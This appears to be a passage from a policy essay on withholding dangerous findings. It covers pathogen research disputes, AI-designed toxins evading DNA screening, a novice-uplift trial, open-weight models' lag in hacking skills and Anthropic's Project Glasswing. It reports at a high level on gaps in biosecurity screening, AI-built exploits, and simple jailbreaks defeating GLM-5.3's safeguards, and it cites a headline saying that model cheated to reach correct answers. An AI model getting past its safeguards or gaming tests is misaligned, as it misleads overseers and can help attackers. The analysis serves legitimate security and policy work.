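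The CDC soon issued an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories that monitor H5N1, based partly on this research. This use is real but modest. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch point out that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, and that health services sequence too few samples quickly enough to act on the results. Nobody has shown that publishing the mutations helped prevent an outbreak, or that an attacker has used them.

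### Horsepox

The last dispute was about a method for rebuilding a virus from DNA ordered from a supplier. David Evans's group at the University of Alberta used it to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox that has apparently disappeared from nature. Tonix, an American drug company, helped pay for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the same method could bring back smallpox, and some argued that nobody should publish it or that Evans should not have done the work.

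Evans told a WHO committee about the result in 2016, and the press reported it in July 2017. Two leading journals declined the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its dual-use committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. When several journals can accept a paper, the most willing one decides whether it is published, much as the most optimistic laboratory decides in the unilateralist's curse.

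The vaccine has protected animals in tests. But when mpox spread around the world in 2022, health services relied on a different vaccine, which American regulators had approved in 2019. Evans also argued that policymakers needed proof that rebuilding a poxvirus was possible. That was a good reason to announce the result, but the announcement had already given them that proof before the methods appeared.

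### From papers to funding

By the time a journal receives a paper, the researchers have their results, their colleagues have often heard about them, and another journal may be willing to publish them. American officials therefore began to intervene earlier. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It issued two more documents in February 2013, and Yandell linked these to the H5N1 controversy in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

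Accidents that had nothing to do with publication then changed the debate. In 2014 staff at federal laboratories found forgotten vials of smallpox, discovered that they had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and may have been exposed to live anthrax. That October the government stopped paying for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more lethal, a type of "gain-of-function" research. The pause at first covered 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let about half of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review panel. In 2019 *Science* revealed that officials had approved new H5N1 work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it.

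The Biden administration issued broader rules in May 2024, to take effect a year later. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the government would not give the public details of the research it reviewed. On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace them and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

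The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if it could have serious consequences for society. One of the seven is bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent. Borderline projects go to a single independent panel, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy has no fixed list of pathogens, so each researcher must judge whether a project falls under it.

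These rules withhold funding but mostly do not restrict publication, only suggesting that journals consider stricter review of sensitive papers. A project like the 1918 reconstruction would now lose its funding, but the horsepox work would not have needed the money, because a private company helped pay for it and the laboratory was in Canada. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

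The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter control, thinks the policy's wording could be too permissive or too restrictive. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, expects the policy to impede the response to future outbreaks.

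Stopping an experiment prevents a leak more reliably than redacting a paper, but it also prevents any defensive benefit. Stopping may be justified for an experiment designed to make a flu virus spread more easily, but it is much harder to justify for research on a disease that already kills more than a million people a year, such as tuberculosis.

### A repair in biology

One biological defence is itself software. Many companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. If someone finds a way round these programs, their makers can repair them.

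In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI tools for designing proteins had created such a weakness. A protein can sometimes keep its shape and function after much of its sequence has changed. They used freely available tools to design thousands of altered versions of ricin, a poison, on computers, without making any of them. When they sent the designs to DNA companies for testing, nearly all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

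Horvitz took a paper on the result to a workshop that October. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute it. The team therefore borrowed a procedure from software security. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials for ten months, and delayed publication until the makers had repaired their programs and customers had widely adopted the new versions.

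The team had to decide whom to tell. Its rule of thumb, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, was that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Jake Beal, who works on one of the screening programs, said there was no point in putting a door behind someone already in the room. The argument about substitutes also applies to individuals. Keeping the secret from these people would have gained nothing, and some of them could write the fix.

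The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team had tested four screening programs on 76,080 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). After the repairs, the programs caught 72 per cent of the variants on average, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. They caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work, according to the team's earlier report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

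The second figure matters more, because a variant that no longer works as a toxin is harmless, but the figure is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested such predictions in the laboratory with safe proteins and found that a design could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that current tools can't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both keeps its activity and escapes screening. So the original weakness was real, but probably less useful to an attacker than the first test suggested.

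### What screening still misses

The repairs help only where a supplier uses them, and some suppliers don't screen orders at all. Others screen but can be deceived, even without AI. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled the order, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's biosecurity consortium. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which removes the supplier's check unless the machine's maker vets its buyers.

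Someone could also order a dangerous sequence in pieces. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four repaired programs still reliably detected the sequences from fragments of only 50 DNA letters, the standard that American guidance sets for October 2026. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions improved. The test included only sequences that at least three of the programs had already detected whole, so it couldn't reveal further gaps among the variants they had missed.

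All these programs look for resemblance to something known. If future design tools can produce working proteins that resemble nothing in the databases, the programs will fail, and nobody has a replacement ready. Wittmann and colleagues want programs that predict what a sequence does. That may be very difficult for short fragments, and suppliers would probably also need to check the customer and their other orders.

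Even imperfect DNA screening makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker than most software defences do, provided that suppliers share what they find. An attacker who tries a hundred exploits against a server may attract no attention, but an order for a single suspicious fragment can prompt a DNA company to investigate the customer.

### Managed access that worked

*Science* published the findings but let the team keep the sensitive data and code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds this material in tiers based on how dangerous it is. Researchers who want it must give their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The arrangement also provides for releasing material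 once it is no longer dangerous and for transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

This settles several of the questions that prevented selective sharing in 2012, including who decides and who pays. But the task was also easier, because relatively few specialists need the data for testing screening programs, whereas dozens of countries might have needed the H5N1 mutations for surveillance. The repair also came first, so everyone who used a repaired program benefited without seeing the withheld material.

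Managed access makes outside scrutiny harder. Employees of the companies that make the screening programs and a member of IBBIS helped write both papers, and anyone who doubts the results has to apply to IBBIS for the data. The independent committee reduces this problem, and publishing its rejection rate would help further. Government agencies, biosecurity groups and policy experts had disagreed about how much to release, and some wanted everything public so that others could build on the work.

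### What a novice gains from AI

Much of the case for restricting AI models in biology concerns people with little training. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Those tests mostly measured the models' knowledge, and a novice who is given a correct procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

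Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this question with a trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The participants used a harmless virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

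| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the result for growing cells came close. Participants with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and got further in most of the steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the evidence in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

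The trial's researchers had expected about 19 per cent of participants to finish without AI and 40 per cent to finish with it. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

Some features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be. The models date from mid-2025, and much better ones are available now. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and specialised tools have since reduced such mistakes.

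In other ways the trial was easier than real life. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and simplified tasks, and never had to combine the steps into a complete project. The companies' biological safety filters were also switched off, so the results are more relevant to open-weight models, or to hosted models whose safeguards have failed, than to hosted models in ordinary use.

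Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If much of the difficulty lies in manual skill, releasing a chatbot won't give novices what they lack, and they will still have the best available help if it is withheld. The trial doesn't measure the effect on people with some laboratory training, who may gain more from a chatbot because they can recognise a wrong answer. They fall in the middle range where Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help attackers most.

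### Withholding the training data

Some researchers would rather restrict the data that make a biological model dangerous. "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy article published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed sorting data into tiers loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open. Stricter controls would apply to a small amount of new data, mainly measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Researchers could still use these data after an identity check or inside a secure computing system.

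*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the proposal with a January report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. In that report, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello suggest similar tiers for the AI tools themselves. Tiers for tools work only while someone controls them, but data controls would still matter after a developer published a model's weights, because nobody could use the restricted data to improve the model.

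The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers then restored part of the missing ability by training it further on public data. Withholding data that anyone can download elsewhere is therefore a weak safeguard. Withholding should work better for measurements nobody has made yet, because making them takes skilled staff and often a high-security laboratory, which a state could provide but an opportunist couldn't.

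The main objection is that defenders need the same data. Vaccine designers also want to know which changes help a virus spread or escape immunity, and an outbreak leaves little time to apply for access. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. The *Science* proposal would leave ordinary genome sequences open, but researchers might not know in advance which of their measurements would fall in a restricted tier.

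Poorer countries might also stop cooperating. In 2007 Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples from the WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Restricting data from such samples to approved laboratories, mostly in rich countries, would give these governments another reason not to share them. And if only one country applied the rules, its researchers would lose access to data that other countries still published.

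The July 2026 policy does not adopt these proposals. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal money unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the policy does cover making a dangerous agent from a computer design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology. A cautious next step would be to restrict a few types of new measurement and record how long defenders wait for access. Without those records, nobody could tell whether the controls delayed vaccine designers more than attackers.

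### Patches and vaccines

Biology differs from software in how quickly a defence can reach people, but the difference depends on which defence they need.

| | Software flaw | Gap in DNA screening | New pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of the time to a defence | 19 days from a public fix to its release in Firefox | 10 months of confidential repair work | 11 months from the Covid-19 genome to Britain's first public vaccinations |
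| Who must act | The maker, then each user | Makers of screening programs, then DNA suppliers | Vaccine makers, regulators, health services and the public |
| Who is left exposed | Users who don't update | Everyone, if some suppliers don't screen | People whom vaccines don't reach |

Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually quickly, helped by years of research on related viruses and heavy government spending. A new vaccine more often takes a decade, and some diseases still have none. The Covid-19 vaccines were quick to develop but slow to deliver, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

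In Commey's model, the value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can develop a fix. Suppose attackers would take five years on average to work out a withheld detail, a rate of 0.2 a year. If defenders need ten months to repair a screening program, their rate is 1.2, and they finish first with probability 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.2), or 86 per cent. If they need ten years to develop a vaccine, their rate is 0.1, and the probability falls to 33 per cent, even with no deadline for publication. Withholding can still be worthwhile for the vaccine, but the benefit comes from delaying attackers rather than from using the time to remove the danger.

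Fewer defenders can also use the information in biology than in software. Thousands of programmers can act on a published software flaw, and many users can protect themselves by turning off the affected feature. Relatively few laboratories can turn the details of a dangerous virus into a vaccine or a test, and the public can do nothing with them. Giving such details only to vetted researchers therefore hinders defenders less than the same restriction would in software. But as the H5N1 dispute showed, someone has to set up the vetting before it is needed and include laboratories in the countries where outbreaks are likely to start.

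The worst case is also more severe in biology than in software. England's hospitals recovered from WannaCry, while the WHO estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. If publishing a finding raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by only one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 1,500 deaths a year. The benefits of publishing, such as a slightly better watch list for bird flu, would have to be large to outweigh that. But nobody knows whether the true figure for any of the four disputed papers was one in 10,000 or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected toll would be less than one death in 60 years.

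## Model weights: how long withholding delayed attackers

Biologists who withhold a dangerous finding seldom know when someone else will publish it. The delay can now be measured for AI models that can hack, but the record is short. Several groups have counted the months open-weight models took to match earlier closed ones. For hacking skills in 2026, most estimates fall between four and seven months, though some attackers probably waited less and others are still waiting.

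### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates an open model's lag by counting the days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on a general index of AI ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's open model Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

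The result depends on when the counting stops. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its count had risen from 64 days to 93. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public could use, and a laboratory may have had an equally good model in private for months before releasing it.

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Lags in hacking skills have mostly been longer.

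### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways for the estimate it published in July. It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or attacking a website. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest called for ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

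AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when it was new. Both ends of AISI's range for the lag, four to seven months, come from GLM-5.2's results. The range was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

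The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who can afford many attempts may therefore prefer a cheaper, slightly worse model.

AISI treats the seven-month figure as the weaker of the two because it comes from tests on only a few simulated networks. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The July estimate measured how long open models took to match closed ones from February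 or earlier. AISI warned against using it to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests into one scale by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Its general ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months, so hacking isn't always the skill in which open models are furthest behind.

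A single score can also hide the step that matters most to an attacker. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed program and the repair, and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running any code it likes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2. That score put it some months behind the best closed models, but it did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while they reached it on 20 on average.

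### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The testers published that fairly reassuring result on 23 July. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4 per cent on the same test.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further in a larger set of simulated workspaces, where the model earned rewards for solving tasks. Some of the tasks involved finding security flaws. Z.ai intended the model to get better at that, but did not expect its score for building exploits to more than double.

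Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards, while selected partners used the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights.

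While it was still withholding the main model's weights, Z.ai published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026). The main model's weights were due around 28 August, and by the end of September people were sharing copies without safeguards.

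Anyone who runs downloaded weights can easily remove the safeguards, so two weeks spent strengthening them could protect little except Z.ai's own hosted service. The partners' early access was probably more useful, but two weeks is a short time to fix anything.

### Almost equal and four months behind

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. In 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

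On 17 September CAISI found that GLM-5.3 trailed the American frontier by about four months. This is compatible with Anthropic's result. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a model that matched Mythos Preview in August would be about four months behind. By August the frontier model was Mythos 5, which was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

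Mythos 5, the newer model, also extended its lead over GLM-5.3 when both had more time. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen reported, Mythos 5 finished 181 exploit-building tasks within two hours and GLM-5.3 finished 105. Within six hours, the totals were 247 and 130, so the lead grew from 76 tasks to 117.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. It competes with Z.ai and sells hosted models with safeguards, so it benefits from a warning about a cheap rival without them. Its claim that the same simple techniques failed against its own models deserves the most caution. But Anthropic gains little by admitting that a free model nearly matches one it had kept from the public.

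Figures from outside Anthropic support the exploit-building comparison. In July, CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, not far above the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The gap may be somewhat larger, because Z.ai's test gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

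*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) describes an experiment like the one Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview, but with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. It built working exploits for six releases, each needing only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 apiece. In June, only Anthropic's approved customers had a model known to do this reliably. By October, anyone with a few thousand dollars could do it.

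The security company Irregular ran tests that were closer to a whole attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so by this measure open models could lag by as much as eight months.

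Some flaw-finding scores also overstate how well models find flaws in unfamiliar code. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 often remembered the original code and could compare the two. Memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it may not distort comparisons between models much.

Epoch AI estimates a longer delay than CAISI does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates may differ partly because of the choice of tests and partly because of the choice of date. When Lee and Barry published on 16 October, Mythos Preview was just over six months old and GLM-5.3 was still the best open model.

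### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June.

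According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, rather than delaying the release. The model still matched the best closed model of June. But the cuts may have held back its hacking ability, because its lag in hacking was more than twice its 64-day lag in general ability.

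| Tester | Open model | Lag in hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. Since 2024 the length of those tasks has doubled every 5.7 months, and open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can, but both can do far more than a year ago.

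### How long each attacker waited

These lags compare models, and an attacker's wait can be shorter or longer. The wait ends as soon as one of the available routes succeeds, which is why Commey's model adds up the rates of all the routes. The next table gives rough waits for an ability similar to Mythos Preview's.

| Route | When | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or stolen access | Unknown | Possibly none |
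| A private equivalent | Late June, if 360 Technology's claim is right | About 80 |
| GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's service, with some functions restricted | 14 August | 129 |
| GLM-5.3's weights on large servers | Around 28 August | About 143 |
| Ready-made copies without safeguards | By 30 September | At most 176 |
| An equally good model on a home computer | Perhaps by April 2027 | Up to a year |

A spy agency that stole the weights would not have needed to wait for Z.ai's open-weight model. American officials suspected in June that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though nobody has made the evidence public. An agency could also turn to a company in its own country. Axios reported in June that the Chinese security company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos. If so, the open-weight lag overstates by at least two months how long withholding delayed the Chinese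 state.

Developers can also train a model to imitate a hosted one, though the provider's filters may slow them down. Graphistry, one of the companies that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that Z.ai had trained it on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but did not prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few about advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary tests without learning to build exploits as well. That would explain Kimi K3's 32 per cent and its lack of any complete exploit. If the explanation is right, the filters delay imitators as well as misusers. But Z.ai overcame the same obstacle within weeks by letting its model practise and rewarding success, so filters probably can't delay a well-funded laboratory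 for long.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for people with little money. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, which requires the memory of at least six of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Flash, with 320 billion parameters, would still need three. Attackers can rent such machines by the hour, so a criminal gang could afford to run the model. A teenager with only a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model that is as capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for home computers match frontier models within a year.

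Attackers can also pay Z.ai to run the model for them, at $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. Z.ai can see what they do and close their accounts, so this option suits those who expect Z.ai not to monitor them closely.

Attackers also need time to learn to use the models, and this delay is harder to measure. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code then circulating wasn't very good, because few criminals yet knew how to use the models well. Better models reduce the skill required, as Fable did for ordinary programming, so this delay will probably shrink.

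In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe doubts that building exploits was ever the main obstacle for most criminals. He describes an underground economy in which no single task is the bottleneck, and argues that what could change it is an AI system that helps with every stage of a break-in and that criminals can run privately. On that view, GLM-5.2 already gave them most of what they needed in June, and withholding Mythos delayed them very little. He may be right about experienced gangs, but GLM-5.2 completed on average only 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's undefended network, so someone who couldn't do the rest still had reason to want a better model. By the end of October, Lambert was reconsidering his own view of the danger (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

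### Whether the announcement sped up the copies

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but publicly described what it could do. This created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because rivals learned that the capability was achievable and roughly how good it was.

Some of what followed fits that worry. In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said publicly that the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year. 360 Technology described its own system as a version of Mythos. The followers also caught up faster than past trends would suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. If closed models had otherwise stayed on trend and open ones had stayed their usual four to seven months behind, an open model would have reached that level 11 to 14 months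 after April. GLM-5.3 nearly reached it on exploit-building in under five months.

But the announcement is only one possible cause. Z.ai unintentionally built a model that was so good at exploits by expanding a training method it already used. Other laboratories that trained models to write better code might have done the same without hearing of Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in April, and its public release would have shown rivals what was possible even if Anthropic had said nothing.

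Nobody has measured whether rivals copy a capability more slowly when a laboratory announces but withholds it than when the laboratory releases it, and there are too few cases to do so well. Anthropic's announcement may have spared imitators some weeks of doubt about whether the work would succeed. But Anthropic could hardly have asked dozens of companies to start repairing their software in April if it had kept quiet.

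## What defenders did with the head start

The companies that Anthropic recruited in April 2026 had about 143 days before anyone could download the weights of a comparable model. The programme, Project Glasswing, is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a dangerous capability first. Large companies used the time to find and fix many flaws in their own software. Volunteer maintainers received thousands of reports of flaws and, by Anthropic's count, had fixed just over 200 of them by November.

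### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic began with about 50 partner organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology companies among them. The partners searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else mainly because it feared that attackers would gain more than defenders at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic therefore did not consider even a hosted public release safe.

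For open-source code, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduced each flaw before reporting it. Details would come out 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a repair if the flaw was repaired sooner. Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the full report is public, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic already had it in April.

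On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many users per partner but leaves out almost every small organisation. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

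In the same announcement, it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 87 days later. The new members therefore had at most about three fifths as much time as the first group.

### Partners' own software

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

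The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and Anthropic did not say how many the partners repaired. In late September, when Fasano and colleagues announced that comparable models had arrived, they still described the head start by the number of flaws found. Firefox is the best evidence that the head start protected people, because Mozilla controls every step from finding a flaw to shipping the repair, and the browser then updates itself. Other companies seem to have done similar work. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Mosk found that software makers with early access repaired flaws as quickly as before, despite having more of them.

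It is less clear that the partners needed Mythos Preview to do this. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 large organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and spending that much more on searching will turn up more flaws. The maintainers of curl, which transfers data for a vast number of other programs, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

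Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that getting flaws patched depends more on who repairs the code than on which model finds the flaws. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through a product called Claude Security. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a stranger to fix it.

### Volunteers' software

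Anthropic published fuller figures for its search for flaws in open-source code. The table shows the status, as of 22 May, of those that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |
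| Installed by users | Not measured |

Nine in ten of the model's findings that people checked were real flaws, but people had checked only 28 per cent of the findings. Maintainers had repaired one in seven of the 530 flaws reported to them, which included 175 that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers had asked for everything. Repairs were fairly quick, at two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and the delay came from the backlog of flaws waiting for attention. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

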